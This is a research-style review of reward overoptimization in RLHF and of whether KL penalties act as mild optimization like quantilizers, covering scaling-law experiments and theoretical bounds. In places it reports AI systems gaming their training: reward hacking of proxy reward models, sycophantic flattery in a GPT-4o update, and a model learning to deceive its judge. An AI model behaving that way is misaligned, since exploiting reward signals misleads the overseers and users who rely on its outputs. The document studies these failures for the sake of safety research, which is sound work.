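# Reward overoptimization and KL-regularized RLHF as mild optimization: what the evidence shows

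## Reward models, KL divergence and the idea of mild optimization

Reward overoptimization is a failure of AI training in which a system's score on a measure of quality keeps rising while its real quality falls. It comes up most often with language models. Developers commonly train these against a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's choices between answers to predict which answer people will prefer. Because these predictions are only roughly right, a language model optimized too strongly for the reward model's score can end up writing answers that score highly but that people dislike.

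The common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the model that training started with, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Some AI alignment researchers see this penalty as a working version of an older idea called mild (or soft) optimization, which means deliberately limiting how hard a system pursues its goal. The best-known formal proposal of that kind is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor presented in 2016.

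### Training on people's preferences

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied it to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The three-step recipe below comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

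The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that hired contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the base policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, it is the probability that the model gives to each possible answer to a prompt.

Next comes the reward model. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a network on every pair within each ranking. Given a prompt x and an answer y, the network outputs a single number, r(x, y). Training makes the following quantity as small as possible on average:

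−log σ( r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, other answer) )

Here σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, so the difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers one to the other. That chance is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% for an answer that scores one point higher.

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, and the reward model, rather than a person, scores the answers. The proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm then shifts the language model's probabilities toward answers that scored well. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a KL penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word), which they said was meant to mitigate overoptimization.

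### Proxy reward, true reward and Goodhart's law

Training raises a score called the proxy reward. The true reward is what the designers want, and nobody can compute it. The two differ for more than one reason. Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on contractors whose choices were not used in training, and the models predicted those choices 69.6% of the time. Some of the errors reflect human disagreement, since the contractors who supplied the training data agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

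The contractors' judgments are also only a proxy for what the designers wanted. Ziegler and colleagues trained one model to summarize news articles, and it learned to copy whole sentences from the article 98% of the time. Labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries in 84% of cases. The team concluded that the labelers were rewarding something other than the quality the team wanted, perhaps because copying is quick to check. A reward model that predicted the labelers' judgments perfectly would have had the same flaw.

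*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the term overoptimization for optimizing against a reward model so much that it hinders the true objective. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this from overfitting, with which it is easily confused. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized model earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but that reward doesn't quite match the true objective. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that help nobody and strings of rare tokens that the reward model happens to score highly. As an example of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, he cites a GPT-4o update of April 2025, after which the chatbot affirmed a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet.

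The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Regressional Goodhart is the mildest. Someone who picks basketball players by height alone will get a decent team, but a worse one than they might expect from the heights, because selecting on an imperfect signal also selects for luck. In extremal Goodhart, strong optimization reaches cases so unusual that the correlation between the proxy and the goal no longer holds, and weak optimization may give no warning of this. In causal Goodhart, someone acts on a proxy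 that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, like carrying an umbrella to make it rain. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent deliberately manipulates the proxy.

Regressional and extremal error matter most for a reward model. Regressional error makes the gains smaller than they look, while extremal error can turn gains into losses. A limit on distance from the base policy looks suited to preventing extremal error in particular, because the base policy's answers are mostly typical ones.

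### Measuring distance from the base policy

Write π₀ for the base policy and π for the policy after optimization. For any answer y, the density ratio π(y)/π₀(y) is how many times likelier the answer has become. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, taken over answers that the new policy gives:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B. The base policy picks A half the time and the new policy picks it 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

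In this case, giving up B altogether produces a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats, so a policy can stop doing things that the base policy did without diverging much from it. The divergence is larger when a policy often does something the base policy rarely did. If the base policy had picked A just 1% of the time, moving to 90% would produce a divergence of 3.8 nats. If it had never picked A, picking A even occasionally would make the divergence infinite.

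Language models have far too many possible answers to compute the sum directly. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert explains that in practice one samples answers from the new model, looks up the log-probability of each token under both models, and adds up the differences. Small differences per token add up quickly. In one task, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 10 nats on continuations 24 tokens long. At that divergence, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times likelier than it was before training, although each token is only about 1.5 times likelier on average.

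### Best-of-n

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which requires no further training. It draws n answers from the base policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Stiennon and colleagues tried values of n up to 2,048 in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and called the method inefficient but simple. They also noted that only the ranking of the answers matters. Doubling every score or stretching the top of the scale doesn't change which answer is selected.

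The usual formula for how far this moves the policy is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 1.84 nats for n = 16. To see where it comes from, line up all the answers that the base policy could give, from worst to best by proxy reward, and let u be an answer's position in the line, from 0 to 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n draws lands below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density ratio at position u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that ratio, over winning answers, is the formula. Two facts follow from the derivation. No answer becomes more than n times likelier than it was, and distance grows very slowly with effort, since doubling a large n adds only about 0.69 nats. Getting to 10 nats this way would take some 60,000 draws for every prompt.

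Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, with 1 earning the higher reward. For any n, best-of-n can at most answer 1 every time, which is a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the original model. The formula gives more than twice that at n = 16 and grows without limit as n increases. It overestimates the divergence because its derivation assumes that the n draws are all different, while a model with only two possible answers often repeats them.

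The correction hardly matters for long answers. Beirami and colleagues showed that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the base policy's most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the formula is off by less than 0.0005 nats at n = 16. For very short answers, such as yes or no, the formula can be very inaccurate, and a chart that relies on it will show best-of-n further from the base policy than it really is.

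### The KL penalty

RLHF proper changes the model itself. With the penalty included, training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E[r] is the average proxy reward and β sets the price of each nat. Ziegler and colleagues had several reasons for the second term. It kept the answers varied and coherent, and it stopped the policy "from moving too far from the range where r is valid".

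This problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes each answer's probability under the base policy, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the rescaling factor. In a short proof, Lambert rearranges the objective into a constant minus β times the divergence between π and π*, so the objective is largest when the two are the same. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes the solution as a generalized form of Bayes' rule, in which the base policy is the prior and the reward serves as the evidence. The same formula holds wherever the reward comes from, including when a program checks answers for correctness and no reward model is involved.

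The two-answer example shows the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Suppose A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, the base policy picks each half the time, and β is 0.455. The factor exp(1/0.455) is about 9, so the odds move from 1:1 to 9:1 and the ideal policy picks A 90% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.9, and its KL divergence of 0.37 nats, multiplied by β, gives a penalty of 0.17, for a net of 0.73. A policy that always picked A would have a reward of 1 but a net of only 0.68. If β is 0.1 instead, the ideal policy picks A more than 99.99% of the time. Unlike best-of-n, this solution depends on the size of the scores as well as their ranking, because each score goes into an exponential.

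Actual training only approximates the ideal. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward in one artificial task, and after training on two million continuations their policy was still well short of it, though longer training closed most of the gap. They also found that runs with the same β could end with quite different KL divergences from the base policy. For some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and used a controller that raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below.

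### Quantilizers

Taylor's proposal came from a worry about agents in general and had no connection to language models. *New paper*, the announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the example of an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market. If its goal includes only profit, a maximizing agent has no reason to avoid a strategy that causes a crash. A more capable agent can find more such strategies, and nobody can list them all in advance.

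Taylor proposed that the agent choose at random among good actions instead of taking the best one. This requires a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a human would be to take each one. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and samples from the kept actions in proportion to their original probabilities. Each kept action becomes 1/q times as likely (an action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability remains), and actions below the cutoff get zero probability.

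If q = 0.1 and there are 1,000 trading plans that a human is equally likely to propose, the quantilizer picks uniformly at random from the 100 with the highest expected profit. If the most profitable plan works by crashing the market, a maximizer always chooses it, while the quantilizer chooses it 1% of the time. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the base distribution is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. Taylor's guarantee about expected harm also follows from the cap of 1/q on the density ratio.

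*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes the quantilizer as a bridge between an imitator and a maximizer. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that have nonzero probability under that distribution. MIRI presents the idea as a formal version of satisficing, which means settling for an outcome that is good enough. An old objection to satisficing is that an agent could get an acceptable result by building a maximizer. A quantilizer avoids this problem as long as handing over control to a maximizer is very unlikely under its base distribution.

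Mild optimization therefore depends heavily on the base distribution, and in 2016 it was not obvious where a good one would come from. A language model trained on human writing is at least a candidate. It assigns a probability to everything it might write, most of what it writes is ordinary, and anyone with access can sample from it. These properties are much of the reason it is appealing to interpret the KL penalty as mild optimization.

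Whether the reading is right depends on whether staying near a base policy prevents Goodhart failures or only postpones them as optimization pressure rises. Best-of-n, the KL penalty and the quantilizer each have a parameter (n, β or q) that can be adjusted from pure imitation to something close to maximization, with the proxy reward improving throughout. Demski and Garrabrant warn that adjusting a quantilizer this way will seem to improve performance while the risk goes up, "until (possibly sudden) failure". KL divergence also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. A shift of 0.37 nats from the base policy could be toward better answers or toward flattery.

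## Experiments on language models: how far a reward model can be optimized

To measure overoptimization directly, people have to judge the policy's answers at many stages of optimization, and detecting small differences in quality takes a great many judgments. To avoid this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Most of the later measurements described here use the same design.

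### A reward model in place of people

The stand-in, or "gold", reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. GPT-3 models trained on demonstrations generated pairs of answers, and the team used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n in some experiments and PPO in others, and tracked the gold score throughout.

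One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, a small proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it selected a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With 30,000 draws, the selected answer was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

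The design captures errors in predicting the labels but not mismatches between the labels and what people really want. Labelers in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment introduced such a mismatch when they rewarded copied summaries. Gao and colleagues also warned that reward models may resemble each other too much for one of them to represent people well.

### The two curves

As optimization continued, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward typically rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and set the base policy's average reward to zero. Two formulas then fit the gold reward:

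Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α is how fast the gold reward improves at first, and β is how fast the improvement wears off. Their values depend on the proxy and the optimization method. In each case, the gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β − β log d for reinforcement learning.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
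|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Whole gain lost at | 4 times the peak's KL | about 7.4 times the peak's KL |

Invented coefficients can illustrate the scale. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 147 draws, and the gold reward there is 1. At 60,000 draws, or 10 nats, the gold reward falls to 0.66. Losing the whole gain would take 16 nats, or about 24 million draws per prompt. For reinforcement learning, α = 1 and β = 0.4 put the peak at 20 nats. This peak is very sensitive to the coefficients, and lowering β to 0.35 moves it to 41 nats. Calculating a safe stopping point in advance would therefore require a precise estimate of β.

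Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. They chose it because the alternatives they tried fit or extrapolated worse, but its slope at d = 0 is infinite, so it can't be right very close to the base policy. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

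### Why the gold reward falls

The team interpreted the coefficients using the four types of Goodhart's law. Take regressional error first. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Then an answer whose proxy reward is x above average has an expected gold reward above average of

x · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The real gain still grows as the apparent gain grows, so this mechanism can never make the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues see the mechanism in the gap between α and the steeper slope of the proxy reward.

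The fall needs another explanation, possibly noise with a different distribution, such as heavy-tailed error. The team attributed most of the fall to extremal error, in which optimized answers move outside the range of the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. On this reading, β measures how fragile the proxy is. Causal error would be hard to distinguish from regressional error in these curves. The experiments didn't isolate any of the mechanisms, so this explanation is an interpretation of the fits.

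Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial error because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model, but they warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models. That warning matters more now because, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that learned to deceive even the gold-standard judge.

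### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. In the reinforcement learning runs, one value of α fit every proxy size, while β fell as the proxies grew. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even large proxies did barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons did.

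Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Quantilizers are motivated by the worry that more capable agents find more ways to exploit a flawed goal. This experiment showed no sign of that, but a comparison of only two policy sizes is weak evidence.

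Gao and colleagues found no clean scaling law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They find that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats.

The part about K has a short proof. Suppose that the gold rewards of the possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the base policy chooses among the answers without regard to reward. For any quantity f that depends on the outcome, a standard inequality gives

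average of f under π ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + log(average of exp(f) under π₀)

Let f be t times the chosen answer's reward above the mean, where t is any positive number. Under the base policy this reward is normally distributed, so the last term equals t²σ²/2. Dividing everything by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A KL divergence of two nats can therefore raise gold reward by at most two standard deviations, and eight nats by at most four. The bound holds even for a policy optimized against the exact gold rewards. The bound also explains why the square root of KL divergence is a natural scale for these curves.

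The part about M follows from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The comparisons give no information about other answers, so a policy can't be expected to beat the best of those 2M, and the expected maximum of N normal draws grows only like √(2 log N). Beyond a KL budget of about log M, more divergence adds no gain. In this idealized model it does no harm either, because the proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data. The theorem only limits the gain, so the decline past the peak must come from real reward models falling short of that ideal.

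To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M), then searched for the best n up to 8,192 on new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold reward, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √log M for the same proxy when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, √log M fit slightly better when the labels were noise-free. The results clearly show that returns to data diminish steeply, but the evidence for the square root is much weaker. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M rises by only 40%.

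These experiments selected or reweighted answers that the base policy had already generated. They did not train a policy or use human labels, so it is not yet known whether the law holds for RLHF as developers practice it.

Another way to move the peak is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies for this iterated RLHF. Divide a total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model. A round covers d/k and earns (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so all k rounds together earn

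d(α − β log d + β log k)

The improvement over a single round is βd log k. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. It can't hold for arbitrarily large k. The extra rounds don't affect regressional error, which shows up in α.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, and training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. For most methods the gains tapered off after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four under every design. A log k term would produce diminishing returns like these, but the experiment didn't test the formula.

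### Overoptimization without a reward model

Some training methods have no separate reward model to exploit. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which is derived from the formula for the optimal policy under the KL-penalized objective, π = π₀ · exp(r/β)/Z. Solving for r gives an answer's reward as β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO substitutes this expression into the usual loss for reward models and trains the language model directly on preference comparisons.

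*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summarizing Reddit posts. The models had 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and were trained at seven values of β, and GPT-4 judged their summaries against those in the dataset. Win rates again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Many runs that allowed a large divergence did best after only a quarter of the training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports a similar early peak, after 30–40% of the data, with a gold reward model as the judge.

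The formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fit them about as well as the reinforcement learning formula did. The finding that win rates rise and then fall is better supported than either formula.

The result casts doubt on the idea that a KL penalty keeps a model safe, since the derivation of DPO includes that penalty. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a dataset contains two judgments, one preferring answer A to B and the other B to A. If the base policy finds A and B equally likely, any policy that keeps them equally likely minimizes the DPO loss. That includes a policy that gives each of them half the probability, as well as one that gives nearly all of it to a third answer, C, which nobody has judged, and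 splits the rest equally between A and B.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments with no KL penalty, but in one set they varied it. The gold reward depended only on the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy, not on the penalty. At a given divergence, the penalty increased the proxy reward but had no measurable benefit in gold reward. A larger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, so its effect was like that of stopping training early.

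If this holds generally, the penalty is mild optimization only in the sense of doing less of it. That can still be valuable, since a policy that stops before the peak doesn't suffer the decline. But choosing the right β then requires knowing roughly where the peak is, and so some independent measure of the true reward. (For some simpler simulated environments, there are stopping rules with proven guarantees.)

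Gao and colleagues saw signs that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also has an implicit penalty, which keeps each update close to a recent version of the policy and so slows the drift away from the base policy. The runs without an explicit penalty were therefore still partly restrained, and the team couldn't explain why the implicit penalty seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit one.

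Later tests mostly agree that the penalty does little on its own. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models and deliberately mislabeled 25% of the comparisons. A KL penalty eliminated overoptimization once its weight reached 0.2, but it significantly lowered the gold reward. They then trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and either used the lowest of the five scores or lowered the score according to how much the models disagreed. With PPO, these ensembles reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance.

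This is the best evidence here that a KL penalty can be useful for more than stopping early, but the benefit depends on first making the proxy harder to exploit. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because all the members can share the same errors.

A more recent test was less favorable to the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a 14-billion-parameter judge, with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. At every weight, the policy came to exploit the judge, and its score from a much larger gold-standard judge declined. This doesn't contradict Coste and colleagues' result at a weight of 0.2. The weight sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of KL divergence, so the same weight can constrain the policy strongly in one experiment and weakly in another,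 and a large enough weight will always keep a policy near its starting point.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL control as a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a flawed proxy but does not fix the proxy. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues instead steer training toward policies whose reward barely changes when the model's parameters change slightly, on the theory that sharp peaks in the proxy reward tend to be errors. In their experiments, this worked better than a KL penalty. They also note that some developers have dropped the penalty when rules, rather than a reward model, determine the reward.

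### Why nats don't compare methods

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning reached its peak, and declined from it, at far higher KL divergence than best-of-n. Best-of-n searches close to the base policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. PPO builds each update on the last, and without a KL penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

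Much of that movement may be unrelated to reward. A policy can change its wording without affecting either reward model's score, and each such change adds to the KL divergence. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behavior a great deal while adding few nats. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is useful for tracking one method but shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

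The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning (PPO) at first needed a larger increase in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher, even though it moved much further from the base policy. A KL limit of 10 nats would allow best-of-n about 60,000 samples per prompt but might stop PPO well before its peak.

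## Theory: whether a KL penalty protects as a quantilizer does

Some commenters on alignment forums describe the KL penalty as a more mathematically elegant version of quantilization. They say developers added the penalty because the text turned incoherent without it, and so arrived at mild optimization by accident. The two methods are similar in that each starts from a base policy that people have some reason to trust and restricts how far optimization can move away from it. But a quantilizer caps the largest density ratio between the new policy and the base policy, while a KL penalty grows with the average logarithm of that ratio. A policy can keep that average low while making a few outputs vastly more likely than the base policy does.

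### What a cap on the density ratio guarantees

Let c(y) be the harm that output y would cause. The designers don't need to know this function, but it must never be negative. A q-quantilizer makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy, so

Σ π(y) · c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(y) · c(y)

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected harm at most ten times the base policy's, however badly the proxy reward describes what the designers want.

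Taylor also proved that no other method does better on these terms. *When to use quantilization*, a forum essay, restates the argument. Suppose the designers know only that the base policy's expected harm is at most k. In the worst case, all of the harm comes from the output with the highest density ratio, so a policy whose highest ratio is t could have an expected harm of t·k. To guarantee that expected harm is at most t·k, the designers must cap every ratio at t. Under that cap, a policy earns the most proxy reward by making the highest-scoring output t times as likely as it is under the base policy, then doing the same for the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/t.

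Best-of-n has the same kind of guarantee, because it makes no output more than n times as likely as it is under the base policy and so multiplies expected harm by at most n. It gets somewhat less proxy reward than a quantilizer with the same cap. The best of ten draws averages the 91st percentile of the base policy's outputs, while a 0.1-quantilizer averages the 95th.

The guarantee fails if hidden effects can be good as well as bad. A base policy may look harmless on average only because rare, large benefits offset rare, large harms, and a quantilizer might discard the outputs that bring the benefits. *When to use quantilization* concludes that only pure imitation has a guarantee in that case.

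### What a KL limit allows

Suppose the base policy causes some disaster with probability p, and the optimized policy causes it with probability a. The KL divergence must then be at least

a · log(a/p) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − p))

A policy can achieve this minimum by leaving the relative probabilities of all other outputs unchanged. If the base policy causes the disaster once in a million times, a 0.1-quantilizer causes it at most once in 100,000. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the base policy is 2.3 nats. Another policy with the same divergence could cause the disaster about 20% of the time.

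| | 0.1-quantilizer | Best of 10 | KL limit of 2.3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 2.3 | 1.4 | up to 2.3 |
| Cap on the density ratio | 10 | 10 | none |
| Highest chance of a disaster with base probability 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 20% |
| Highest chance of a disaster with base probability 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 100 billion | about 9% |

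Making the disaster a million times rarer under the base policy only halves the probability that the KL limit allows. In general, a limit of K nats keeps the probability of an outcome below roughly (K + 0.7)/log(1/p), where p is its probability under the base policy, and this bound falls very slowly as p shrinks. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) states that a KL limit ensures that very bad outcomes stay very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy. That claim is too strong, although an outcome with a base probability of zero does stay impossible.

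A KL limit permits such a policy, but whether training would favor it depends on the proxy reward. In the ideal KL-penalized policy, the odds of the disaster grow by a factor of exp(Δ/β), where Δ is how much higher the disaster scores than everything else. Raising its probability from one in a million to 20% takes a Δ of 12.4β. With β = 0.1, the reward model would have to overrate the disaster by 1.24 points relative to everything else, on a scale where a one-point lead predicts a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Without such an error, training gives the policy no incentive to make the disaster more likely.

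A bounded proxy reward restores a cap. If all scores lie within a range of width R, the ideal policy makes no output more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference policy. This cap is loose, at about 22,000 for R = 1 and β = 0.1.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, justify the penalty on other grounds. Without the penalty, the ideal policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring output. With the penalty, the ideal policy is a Bayesian posterior, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence, and training approximates that posterior by variational inference. This view explains why the penalty preserves variety and fluency, but it offers no protection against a bad reward model. If the reward model overrates a disastrous output, the inflated score raises that output's probability in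 the posterior.

Commenters replying to this argument on the Alignment Forum disagreed about the purpose of the penalty. One called staying near the original distribution a hack, since people usually want the best answer and could reward variety directly if they valued it. Another replied that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on hard questions, and that staying close to existing text is then an important defense against bad feedback.

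### Quantilizing one step at a time

The quantilizer's guarantee also weakens if an agent quantilizes each step of a long task separately, because the caps on the density ratio multiply. Over T steps, the ratio can reach (1/q)ᵀ. For example, if a disaster takes six harmful steps and the base policy takes each with probability 0.1, the base policy completes all six once in a million attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer completes them every time if the proxy reward always ranks the harmful step highest.

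To hold the overall factor at 10 across six steps, the agent would have to keep the top 68% of the distribution at each step. If it quantilized a 1,000-token answer token by token, it could discard only the bottom 0.23% at each token, which leaves almost no room for optimization. Treating the whole answer as one action avoids the problem, as best-of-n does when it scores finished answers, but an agent that acts many times in the world can't always do this.

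According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a later forum essay, extends the idea to problems with many steps by assuming that the hidden harm is a separate penalty at each step. An efficient algorithm can then find the best policy. The assumption excludes the six-step disaster, in which each step is harmless unless the agent also takes the other five.

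### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL limit can fail even more completely if the reward model sometimes makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is not, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no gain in true reward, even though their KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

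The construction is short. Choose a high threshold t, and raise the probability of a proxy reward above t to c/t, leaving relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. The average proxy reward rises by at least about c, because outputs with a combined probability of c/t now earn more than t each. Let F(t) be the base policy's probability of exceeding t. The KL divergence is then at most about

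(c/t) · log(1/F(t))

For a heavy-tailed reward, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so raising the threshold shrinks the divergence toward zero while the gain stays at c or more, for any c.

Suppose F(t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. The divergence is about 0.15 nats with a threshold of 1,000 and about 0.0003 nats with a threshold of a million. The true reward can barely change at the smaller divergence. If it is normally distributed, the σ√(2K) bound from the scaling-law proof limits its gain to about 0.02 standard deviations. If proxy rewards instead had an exponential tail, F(t) = e⁻ᵗ, the same construction would require about 10 nats at any high threshold.

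The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence, in which case the true reward may improve too. The extreme outputs would also have to appear during training, where developers could notice them as outliers. A bounded reward rules the problem out, but bounds can distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to take huge losses into account.

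The result reverses if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is also light-tailed and has no upper limit. The ideal policy's true reward then grows without limit as β approaches zero.

Heavy-tailed errors also limit what quantilizers can achieve. Kwa and colleagues also studied selecting outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. A quantilizer does this, and a smaller q means a higher threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the selected outputs falls back to the base policy's level as q approaches zero, because a very high score then almost always comes from a huge error rather than a good answer. The quantilizer's cap on harm still holds at any fixed q, though, whereas the bad policies in the KL theorem exist under every KL limit.

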